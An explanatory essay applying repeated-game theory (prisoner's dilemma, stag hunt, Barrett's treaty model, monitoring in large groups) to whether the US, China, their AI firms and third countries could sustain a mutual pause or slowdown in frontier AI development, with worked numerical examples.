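# Repeated-game cooperation over AI with many players: rival states, their competing firms and third countries

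## Repeated games and the players in AI development

In a repeated game, the same players face the same kind of choice many times and can react to what the others did before. Game theorists use repeated games to explain how rivals with no authority above them can still hold each other to a bargain. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use them to ask whether the United States and China could both slow down, or both take more care, while each fears that the other will press ahead. These writers usually consider two players, but AI development involves two governments, competing companies under each, and developers in other countries.

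### From one round to many

Most of these arguments start from the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, pursued game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player who defects gains now at the other's expense. In the version below, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

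| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A either way. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Each player's own payoffs are reason enough to defect, even if they don't think badly of the other player or know the other's payoffs. Promising beforehand to cooperate does not help if nobody can enforce the promise.

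Repetition helps only if the players do not know which round is the last. Suppose they know that there will be ten. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both defect in it. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore cannot secure cooperation in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The role of decentralized punishment*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), sets out this argument and explains that it does not hold when the game has no known end, because a player who defects always risks losing the benefits of future cooperation.

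How much that future weighs depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next round compared with this one. Let both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

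5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperation holds when 3/(1 − d) is at least 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. A player who defects gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. At d = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At d = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

A player's d can be low because the player is impatient or because the game might end. A government might value next year at 0.9 of this year but see only an even chance that the contest will still be open by then. Its effective d is then 0.45, so it should defect. The second reason matters for AI because some strategists expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work, to gain a "decisive strategic advantage"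 that lets it dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies that expectation as a central assumption behind calls to race. If the expectation is right, the loser may never get a round in which to retaliate.

Permanent retaliation is an extreme threat. A milder one is reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat deters less because it forgives. A player can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, earning 5, then 0, then 5 again. With the payoffs above, this beats steady cooperation unless d is at least 2/3. Another weakness, which the FAO text points out, is that one mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off an endless chain of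 retaliation.

Any threat of this kind depends on monitoring, meaning the information players get about what the others did, and that information may be noisy or late. Under the harsh rule, if B learns of A's defection one round late, A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the d needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

The general result is called the folk theorem. If the players care enough about the future and can see what the others do, repetition can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more on average than mutual defection would. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone. The theorem therefore shows that rivals can sustain mutual restraint, but gives no reason to expect that they will.

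### What "cooperate" and "defect" could mean

In the simplest reading, cooperation means pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a pace of development anywhere from a full pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

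An older reading of cooperation is about how carefully companies develop AI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield worried that competition would push companies to spend too little on making their systems safe and secure. They defined cooperation as developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others would do the same. On this reading, a company defects when it cuts its safety testing short, regardless of how fast it develops AI.

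Disclosure also matters, because companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm gains a capability and when its rival can observe it. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before the rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. This is the late-monitoring problem from the worked example in a more complex setting. The lag also lets a player cooperate and defect at once, for instance by running every agreed safety test on its released models while hiding its progress on the next one.

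### Why the payoffs are in dispute

Different kinds of conduct may need to be modelled as different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even when sure that the other will cooperate, whereas a player in a stag hunt who is sure of the other's cooperation prefers to cooperate, and defects only out of fear that the other will defect.

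For the geopolitical race, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the bleaker model. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with a weight on the rival's capability. A country that pauses alone falls behind at once, so each side cuts safety work to the minimum. Much of this conclusion depends on the formula having no term for a catastrophe that strikes both countries. The paper omits that term because it treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a later one.

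Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the risk of catastrophe back into the payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone pays 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then lower the payoff for a joint race to 1, because a race makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may fail to dominate if rivals steal its models or sabotage its data centers. They raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5, because cooperation lowers the risks and brings other gains. The result is a stag hunt with the same four numbers as the table above, except that joint restraint now pays 5 and racing alone pays 3.

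They warn readers to rely only on the order of the numbers. Taken literally, though, these payoffs mean a player should cooperate once it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do so. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the general point in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the worse a joint race looks compared with joint restraint, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will hold back, so its inspections don't have to be as reliable. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state would do better by defecting even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate.

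Much of the disagreement is about how likely and how bad a disaster would be. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate this. Two players who always develop safely get 59 each. If nothing went wrong, two who always develop unsafely would get 68 each, and an unsafe player facing a safe one would get 121.6, leaving the safe one 5.4. The unsafe payoffs shrink as the probability that accumulated risk wipes them out rises. If that probability is below about 0.13, both players prefer the race. Between 0.13 and 0.52 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and between 0.52 and 0.92 in a stag hunt. Above 0.92, safe development is best whatever the other player does. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar order in their model, where only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between.

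Two countries can also face different games. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leading state and a lagging one that each choose to race or pause, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In one of their four "worlds", the leader is frightened enough to pause, while the laggard sees an opportunity and races. The incentive for both to race is strongest when they are almost level. Governments in this model act on the losses they perceive, so the same facts can produce different games in Washington and Beijing.

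### Who the players are

Fudenberg and Koh model a game between two companies, and Roussel and colleagues model one between two states. The same mathematics can easily be applied to either, and Fudenberg and Koh remark that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the world has more than two powers, but justify their choice by the extreme concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. That is a fair reason to focus on two countries, but a weaker one for treating each country as a single decision-maker, because most of the talent in both works inside rival companies.

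The table lists the main actors in late 2026. The companies in the first two columns are each country's leading developers. A third-country developer is one based in neither the United States nor China.

| Level | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | Federal government | Central government | France, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and others |
| **Companies** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Zhipu AI | Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Naver (South Korea), Humain (Saudi Arabia) |

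Actors in the top row deal with each other through diplomacy, and those in the bottom row compete commercially. Laws, subsidies and lobbying connect the two rows within each column. Without the last column, twelve actors remain, which makes 66 pairs. Only one of those pairs consists of the two governments, and twenty consist of competing companies from the same country.

The shorthand "the US and China" can hide who made a move. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a unilateral moratorium on the grounds that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite this as a typical argument for racing. The argument treats one company's business plan as China's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2025 research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that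 neither public rhetoric nor the visible flow of resources showed China to be pursuing a race to AGI. These observations can both be true, so whether China was defecting depends on whether Alibaba's plans count as China's.

The same difficulty arises on the American side. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI development. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for such pacing. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder what had been offered, since the four executives could not commit Washington and their statements did not commit them to one another.

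Companies' decisions also affect users in rival states. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, note that Altman chose to shut Chinese users out of OpenAI's models, while anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them locally. They see global AI competition as a stag hunt and find bargaining power outside the United States and China, in Saudi Arabia's energy, France and Israel's specialized applications, and India's engineers. This bargaining power does not establish whether developers in such countries are close enough to the frontier to upset a bargain.

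Adding players tends to make cooperation harder, and a government can keep only those international commitments that its companies and other domestic actors will accept. Still, an agreement would not have to bind all 66 pairs of players, and writers disagree about whose choices must be tied together. Some would tie US choices to China's and leave each government to manage its own firms. Others would start with the firms, bargain with governments and firms together, or include third countries from the start. Some doubt that any such agreement would hold and favor staying ahead instead.

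## Why cooperation gets harder as players are added

Political scientists explained in words why large groups struggle to cooperate before economists worked out the conditions. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Oye gave three reasons why states with no authority above them find it harder to cooperate as their number grows.

Adding players makes a deal harder to find. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to discover what both could accept. Oye argues that in 1914 it was far harder even to establish which actors mattered and what each wanted. A larger group is also more likely to include a bad partner, such as a state that cares little about the future, cannot tell cooperation from defection, or is too weak at home to carry out a policy of reciprocity. If each player independently has a 90 percent chance of being a reliable partner, the chance that all of them are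 reliable is 81 percent with two players but only 28 percent with twelve.

Oye's last reason is that punishment is harder to confine to the defector in a larger group. Retaliation between two players falls only on the defector, but in a larger group, a player who retaliates by defecting also hurts everyone who kept the bargain, and they may then defect too. In 1914, retaliating against one member of an alliance amounted to retaliating against all of them.

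In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the closing essay of the same collection, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane called this the "sanctioning problem" and described three forms of it. First, the players may be unable to identify the defector. Second, they may know who it is but be unable to punish it alone. The Hanseatic League, a federation of medieval trading towns, could not punish the English privateers who preyed on it, so it retaliated against English merchants in its towns, and the conflict escalated. Third, the players may be able to punish the defector, but each prefers to leave the burden to someone else.

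A company that its government only partly controls is in some ways like those privateers. Suppose one American developer secretly trains a model larger than an agreement allows, and China responds by releasing all its companies from the agreement. The American companies that kept to the limit then lose as much as the one that broke it.

### When an extra player helps

These tendencies do not determine what happens in a particular case. Two examples with perfect monitoring, in which everyone sees every move immediately, show that adding players can by itself make cooperation either harder or easier.

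In the first, n firms share a profit of 1 in every round, so each gets 1/n. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one round. After that the firms compete so hard that nobody earns anything again. Cooperating is worth (1/n)/(1 − d) and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation holds when

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Each new firm reduces the share the others keep by cooperating and increases the share each could take from its rivals by defecting. Suppose a firm values next year at 0.95 of this year and sees a 10 percent chance that the contest will be over by then. Its effective d is 0.855, which is high enough to sustain cooperation among six such firms but not seven.

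In the second example, each player can spend 1 on something that returns m to every player, including the one who paid. Since m is less than 1, nobody contributes for the sake of their own return, but everyone gains if all contribute and nm is greater than 1. A player who stops contributing saves 1 and loses m, a gain of 1 − m. If the others then stop forever, that player loses nm − 1 in every later round. Cooperation holds when

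d ≥ (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)).

With m = 0.6, the gain from defecting is 0.4 for any group size. The loss in each later round grows from 0.2 with two players to 1.4 with four and 5 with ten, so less patient players can still cooperate. This depends on m staying the same as players join. If each contribution instead produces a fixed total of 1.2, split equally among the players, m shrinks as the group grows and the required d rises.

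| Players | Lowest d if one player can seize the whole profit | Lowest d if each contribution returns 0.6 to every player | Lowest d if each contribution returns 1.2 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Customers, scarce engineers and a decisive strategic advantage resemble the seizable profit, because the others lose what one player takes. Safety from an AI catastrophe resembles the contributions, since one country's protection does not use up another's. Which of the two right-hand columns applies depends on where the danger comes from. If every developer adds a separate danger, one developer's restraint is worth the same to everyone however many developers there are, and m holds steady. If ten developers each account for a tenth of some fixed danger, one developer's restraint does much less to protect everyone.

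Most decisions in AI development involve both private gain and shared risk. A company that ignores a pause wins customers from its rivals but also raises the risk to everybody. Adding competitors therefore increases the temptation to defect, and may or may not increase what the defector stands to lose.

### Threats that a large group would not carry out

The encouraging figure of 0.07 for ten players depends on a drastic threat to stop contributing for good if any one player stops. Each player earns 5 a round while all ten contribute. If one stops and the other nine keep contributing, the nine still earn 4.4 each. If they stop too, they earn nothing from then on. The nine would therefore do better to keep contributing, and a player who expects them to do so has little reason to contribute.

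*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) builds on this difficulty by requiring an agreement to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the other players would still want to punish a violator when the time came. Diplomats can meet whenever they like, so they cannot credibly promise to keep punishing when a fresh start would suit them all.

His model has N identical countries. When z of them cooperate, the payoffs in that round are

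- bz for a country that defects
- ez − c for a country that cooperates

Here c is what a country gives up by cooperating, while b and e are how much each cooperating country adds to the payoffs of defectors and cooperators, respectively. (Barrett writes d for e, but here d is the discount factor.) Barrett assumes that c is greater than e and that e is at least as large as b. A country always gets more in a single round by defecting, but the countries together do best if all cooperate. The earlier example with m = 0.6 has b and e both equal to 0.6 and c equal to 1.

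Barrett then makes the countries almost perfectly patient, so impatience is no obstacle. Under permanent retaliation, any number of them could cooperate. But if one country defected by accident, they would all prefer to start cooperating again. He therefore considers a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than any of the others. A country that defects once must cooperate for one round while all the others defect. Then everyone goes back to cooperating.

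In the punishment round only the offender cooperates, so each punisher gets b. If the punishers forgave the offense and everyone cooperated, each would get eN − c. They prefer to punish only if b is at least eN − c, which gives the limit

N ≤ (b + c)/e.

With m = 0.6 the limit is 2.67, so full cooperation can hold only between two countries. With three, each punisher gets 0.6 by punishing and 0.8 by forgiving. Under these same payoffs, cooperation had seemed easier to sustain among ten players than between two.

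Barrett's examples show how much the limit can vary. When b and e are 3 and c is 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. When b is 2, e is 3 and c is 10, at most four can. When b and e are 1 and c is 149, up to 150 can, but each gives up 149 to receive 150, a gain of 1. With the first set of values, 150 countries would each gain 446 from full cooperation, but they could not sustain it.

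Barrett concludes that a large group can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small. A higher e makes cooperation more valuable, but it also means punishers lose more in a round without cooperation. A higher c makes cooperation less valuable and a round without it more attractive. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, four players split a return of 1.2, and a punisher gets 0.3 by punishing and 0.2 by forgiving. The threat to punish is therefore credible, but the agreement it protects is worth only 0.2 a round to each player.

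Barrett finds that it does not help to have only some of the countries suspend cooperation to punish an offender. The countries that went on cooperating during the punishment would be better off if everyone forgave the offender, so they would want to renegotiate. Even if the punishers could compensate one another, their combined payoff would be highest when either all of them or none of them defected.

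When b equals e, cooperation is worthwhile only if N is greater than c/e, and self-enforcing only if N is at most 1 + c/e. Both conditions hold only when every member is indispensable, meaning that if any one left, the rest would gain nothing by carrying on. The United States and China might each be indispensable to a pause at the frontier, because neither seems likely to hold back for long while the other races. The fifth-largest American developer is less clearly indispensable, because if it cheated, the others might well tolerate it rather than give up the pause.

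Barrett's theorem covers only identical countries that can punish each other only by ceasing to provide the shared benefit. He notes that trade sanctions, like those in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, can deter countries when that threat cannot. He also confines his theory to states. Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce if their cooperation is legal, and they may be unable to renegotiate openly if it is illegal. His limit therefore does not apply directly to companies under a single government.

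### Failing to comply and failing to join

Defection in a repeated game can mean breaking an agreement or never joining it. Barrett separates the two by assuming that every country keeps every treaty it signs. In his model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then decide jointly whether to cooperate, and each outsider chooses on its own.

Suppose each of five countries gets 3z for defecting and 3z − 4 for cooperating, where z is the number of countries that cooperate. If two join an agreement and cooperate while three stay out, the members get 2 each and the outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get only 5, so it stays out. If one member left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing, so they stay in. Even though the members comply perfectly, the three outsiders still free-ride, meaning that they benefit from the members' restraint without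 restraining themselves.

Barrett argues that an agreement able to deter countries from leaving will also deter them from cheating, because the worst a member can do by cheating is behave as it would outside the agreement. For AI, this means that better inspections solve only part of the problem. They may catch a member that exceeds a limit on training, but a country that never accepted the limit has no commitment for inspectors to check.

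One response is to cooperate in a smaller group. Oye discusses the drawbacks. The gains are usually smaller, and the deal often harms excluded countries, leading them to undermine it or push for a wider one. Sometimes a small group cannot achieve its goal at all. Two countries can open their markets to each other whatever the rest do, but an embargo on critical technology can fail if one supplier keeps selling.

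AI agreements can be of either kind. Two companies that share methods for testing dangerous models gain something even if nobody else joins. A pause meant to let safety research catch up is more like the embargo, because one outsider with comparable capabilities could create the danger the pause was supposed to prevent. An outsider far behind the frontier would matter less, at least for a while.

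*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models the choice between a small, demanding agreement and a large, undemanding one. The most powerful state decides how much effort to ask for, knowing that some states will refuse if it asks for too much. If it is far stronger than the others, it gathers a narrow coalition whose members contribute a great deal, while a weaker leader gathers a broader coalition and asks less of each member. Members can also try to exclude outsiders from the benefits, which is moderately difficult for market access and prohibitively difficult for a stable climate. In this respect, access to advanced chips is more like market access, and a lower risk of catastrophe is more like a stable climate.

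### What noise does to a large group

We have assumed so far that everyone sees who defected. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how much harder cooperation becomes in a large group when accidents and imperfect information make it uncertain who defected.

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever any player defects, but doesn't identify the defector. If nobody ever makes a mistake, the alarm can support cooperation in a group of any size, because it goes off only when someone defects on purpose. But suppose each player has a 5 percent chance of defecting by accident in every round. With two players who both mean to cooperate, the alarm goes off in about 10 percent of rounds. With twelve it goes off in 46 percent, and with fifty in 92 percent. In the group of fifty, a player who defects on purpose raises the chance of an alarm from 92 percent to nearly 100, so the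 others learn almost nothing from the alarm and the defector has little to lose.

In AI, such an accident could be a training run that a team starts without approval, or an error in a company's count of its computing power. A government that intends to comply may also fail to notice what one of its companies is doing.

The general result depends on the ratio

(1 − d)N/C.

Here 1 − d measures impatience and N is the number of players. C is the channel capacity of the monitoring, the most that the available signal can reduce uncertainty about what the individual players did in a round. When the ratio is very large, cooperation is impossible, and the players on average do nearly what would be best for them individually if the game had only one round. If the group grows from two to twelve and C stays the same, 1 − d must fall to a sixth of its value to keep the ratio constant. For example, a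 group of two with d = 0.7 has the same ratio as a group of twelve with d = 0.95.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also put a ceiling on how much temptation a group can resist. Let the temptation be what a player could gain by defecting for one round, averaged over all players. In any equilibrium it cannot exceed

K × √(d/(1 − d) × C/N),

where K depends on the amount of noise and the range of the payoffs. With the same patience and information, a group four times as large can resist at most half as much temptation. The ceiling applies even if only a mediator sees the signal and gives each player private advice. An international agency with confidential data would therefore face it too, since the ceiling depends on how much information exists and not on who holds it.

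Whether C grows with the group depends on what the monitors measure. A market price or a fishery's total catch is a single figure no matter how many people contribute to it. When an online marketplace rates each seller separately, every new seller adds information. For AI, worldwide chip sales or the general pace of progress would be an aggregate signal, like the market price. Reports on each developer's largest training runs would work like the seller ratings, and would keep N/C roughly constant as developers joined.

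Companies may resist such reports to protect trade secrets. A common way to reassure them is to publish statistics that hide what each developer did, but this could undermine cooperation because it also hides who was responsible for a breach. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) studies signals that satisfy differential privacy, a standard from computer science under which one person's data can have only a small effect on what gets published. When the standard is strict enough and the discount factor is fixed, repetition has almost no effect, and in every round the players act approximately as they would in a single game.

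Adding a player makes cooperation much harder to monitor only if that player could gain by cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market in which one seller is tempted to cut quality and the buyers have no reason to cheat. Monitoring the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. Similarly, a country that has no prospect of training a frontier model, and so could not gain by racing, could join a pause without making it much harder to monitor.

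### Random audits and targeted punishment

A group with limited information can use random audits to monitor all its players. In the scheme that Sugaya and Wolitzky analyze, each player has the same chance of being audited in every round, and the public learns what the audited players did. The scheme can support cooperation if (1 − d)N log(N)/C is small enough. This is the earlier ratio multiplied by log(N), which is only about 2.5 for twelve players. Apart from this factor, no other way of monitoring could do better.

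Suppose a developer gains 0.4 by defecting for a round, and auditors visit each developer in one round out of four. A fine of more than 1.6 makes the average penalty larger than the gain. The developer does not know when the auditors will come, and no other developer's mistake can trigger its fine. In the repeated game, worse treatment in later rounds takes the place of the fine. This response is called targeted punishment because it falls mainly on the defector.

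A cartel of maple syrup producers in Quebec uses targeted punishment. It has more than 7,000 members, who make over 90 percent of Canada's syrup, and it monitors what each of them sells. A producer who breaks the rules may be searched and fined, have syrup impounded and eventually lose the farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that fear of a price war does not seem to be why producers comply. The cartel has a government's backing, which targeted punishment may require. No body has such backing over both American and Chinese developers.

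The favorable result for audits also requires the gain from a single round of defection to stay bounded as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this condition fails for firms competing on price in a market that expands with the number of firms, because the gain from undercutting the others grows with the market. A decisive strategic advantage could create the same problem. If one undetected training run might win the whole contest, a later fine would be a weak deterrent even with frequent audits.

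### Why collective punishment fails in large groups

The alternative is collective punishment, which responds to defection by hurting everyone, for example by ending the whole agreement. David Hume thought this would work for two neighbors draining a meadow, because each would see that his failure meant "the abandoning of the whole project," but he did not think a thousand people could manage it. Sugaya and Wolitzky's third result supports him. If rewards and punishments must move all players' future payoffs together, a large group can cooperate only if 1/(1 − d) is exponentially large relative to the number of players.

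Suppose every player suffers a loss F when the number who appear to have cooperated falls below some threshold. Cooperation then requires two conditions. First, F multiplied by the chance that one player's conduct decides whether the group meets the threshold must be at least as large as the gain from defecting. Second, F multiplied by the chance that the group misses the threshold even though everyone meant to cooperate cannot exceed what the players have to lose.

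As the group grows, accidents make the total more variable, and the group fails by bad luck much more often than any one player's conduct changes the result. Lowering the threshold improves the ratio between these two chances only by making both tiny, so F must be enormous to deter anyone. The players' future payoffs limit F, and they are large enough only if the players are almost perfectly patient.

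Better monitoring does not remove this obstacle, even if everyone can see exactly what each player did, because collective punishment does not depend on who defected. This is a strong reason to prefer targeted punishment even when the parties have little information.

These results describe what happens as groups become large, and they do not give a maximum number of AI developers. They also assume that accidents are independent, but companies under one government might breach an agreement together in response to the same order or loophole. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open how far a weaker assumption would change the result.

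### A pause that ends once anyone cheats

Suppose that each member of an all-or-nothing pause has a 5 percent chance of an accidental breach in every round, that every breach is detected, and that the first one ends the pause for good. With n members, the pause survives each round with probability 0.95 to the power n. Because nothing that happens after the pause ends counts, this probability multiplies every player's d.

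| Members | Average number of rounds before a breach ends the pause | Effective d when true d is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.54 |

With two members, the effective d is 0.81, which is high enough in all three of the earlier examples. With four, it drops to 0.73, just below the 0.75 required when a defector can seize the whole profit and the 0.78 required when a fixed benefit is split. With ten, it is far too low in both cases. It is still high enough in the remaining example, where every contribution returns 0.6 to everyone, because the stakes grow with each added member. Even so, a pause among ten members would last only two or three rounds on average, without anyone meaning to break it.

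By Barrett's argument, if the pause is very valuable, its members will want to keep it even after a breach, and a developer that expects them to forgive the breach may cheat. If the members do end the pause in response, they lose the protection that brought them together. A threat to end a pause over any violation is therefore either hard to believe or very damaging to carry out, unless the group is small or the pause is worth little.

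Members could instead respond to a first breach by auditing the offender more often or cutting off its supply of chips, and end the pause only if the breach is by a member the others cannot do without. They would still have to be willing to impose these measures. Chip suppliers lose sales when they refuse a customer, and each country may hope that another will bear the cost, as Axelrod and Keohane warned. But losing one customer is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the whole agreement, so the threat is easier to believe.

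### Does fear of a rival's gain fade with more players?

Extra players can also make cooperation easier. States may care about doing better than their rivals as well as about doing well. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states and is a good reason to model their relations as a prisoner's dilemma, but finds that its effect weakens when there are more than two competitors.

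Suppose each state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all its rivals. If there are only two states and a deal gives each a gain of 1, both end up with 0 and have no reason to sign. If a third state stays outside the deal, each signatory gains 1 while its rivals gain 0.5 on average, so it comes out 0.5 ahead. With twelve states, ten of them outside the deal, each signatory comes out 0.91 ahead. Two rivals that refuse to deal with each other may also fall behind others that are willing to cooperate.

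The security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* includes only one rival, the case in which concern about relative gains most harms cooperation. If there were several comparable AI powers, each would have more to gain from a deal with any one of the others than if it had only one rival.

Realists, who hold that states fear one another's relative gains because no authority protects them, did not accept Snidal's argument. In a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with a further proof.

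For AI, much depends on how a state weighs its rivals. The calculation above weighs them equally, but Snidal allows that relative gains can still matter when a small number of states are central. If officials in Washington measure their security against China alone, an advance by France or India does little to ease their alarm at a Chinese gain. Extra players would weaken this fear only if they came close enough to the frontier to worry both powers, and by then they could also break a pause.

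## The case for treating the United States and China as the two players

Each added player tends to make a bargain harder to find, monitor and enforce, which is a reason to keep the number at two. People who favor a bilateral bargain accept that companies and other countries matter, but they think Washington and Beijing could between them restrain almost every developer able to cause a catastrophe. They also think each government should answer to the other for what happens on its own territory.

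Much of the case for treating the United States and China as the two players is that they have most of the vast computing power and scarce talent needed to train frontier models. An agreement between them would therefore cover nearly all the leading developers.

Each government also has legal powers over its own companies that no foreign state or international agency has. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that China's internet regulator supervises assessments for licensing chatbots and that Chinese law requires a registry of algorithms. The US government decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to Chinese customers. Either government might fail to make its companies keep an international agreement, but nobody else could lawfully order them to.

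Punishment is also simpler with two players, because retaliation falls only on the defector. Under some payoffs, Barrett's limit allows full cooperation to be sustained between two countries but not among three. Suppose an American company secretly trains a model above an agreed limit. China does not need to know which company did it, because it can hold the US government responsible. The US government has the investigators and courts to find and punish the company. American companies that complied would suffer from any Chinese retaliation, so they would have a reason to want their government to police the others.

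Supporters of a joint lead can also point to the Cold War. Werbach recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union, though adversaries, both wanted to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and created a regime to restrain the spread of nuclear weapons. Most other countries joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons. A joint lead on AI may likewise win over most countries without binding the few that are keenest to stay out.

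Werbach adds that the alternatives are getting weaker. Because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, he expects China's influence in international organizations to grow, while the organizations may matter less. He concludes that solving the hardest problems of AI oversight requires both dominant countries to take part directly.

### A two-state model of a pause

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field) argue that either country would gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues built their two-state model to find out when that is true.

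Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. One of them then builds superintelligence. The result is either a safe win for one state and a safe loss for the other, or a catastrophe for both. The choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic resources. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, lies between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
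- The cost of losing control, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory. When it is large, the leader's chance of winning is closer to even.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a state races and wins, and no chance if it pauses and wins. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. In an earlier survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. These answers make 15 percent a defensible assumption, but they do not measure the risk.

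Let s be the chance that a state's win would be safe, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and let s′ be the same for its rival. If p is the state's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chances as much as a 0.15 increase in its relative capability would.

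Suppose the two states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. These are its expected payoffs for three values of C:

| The state and its rival | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
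| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

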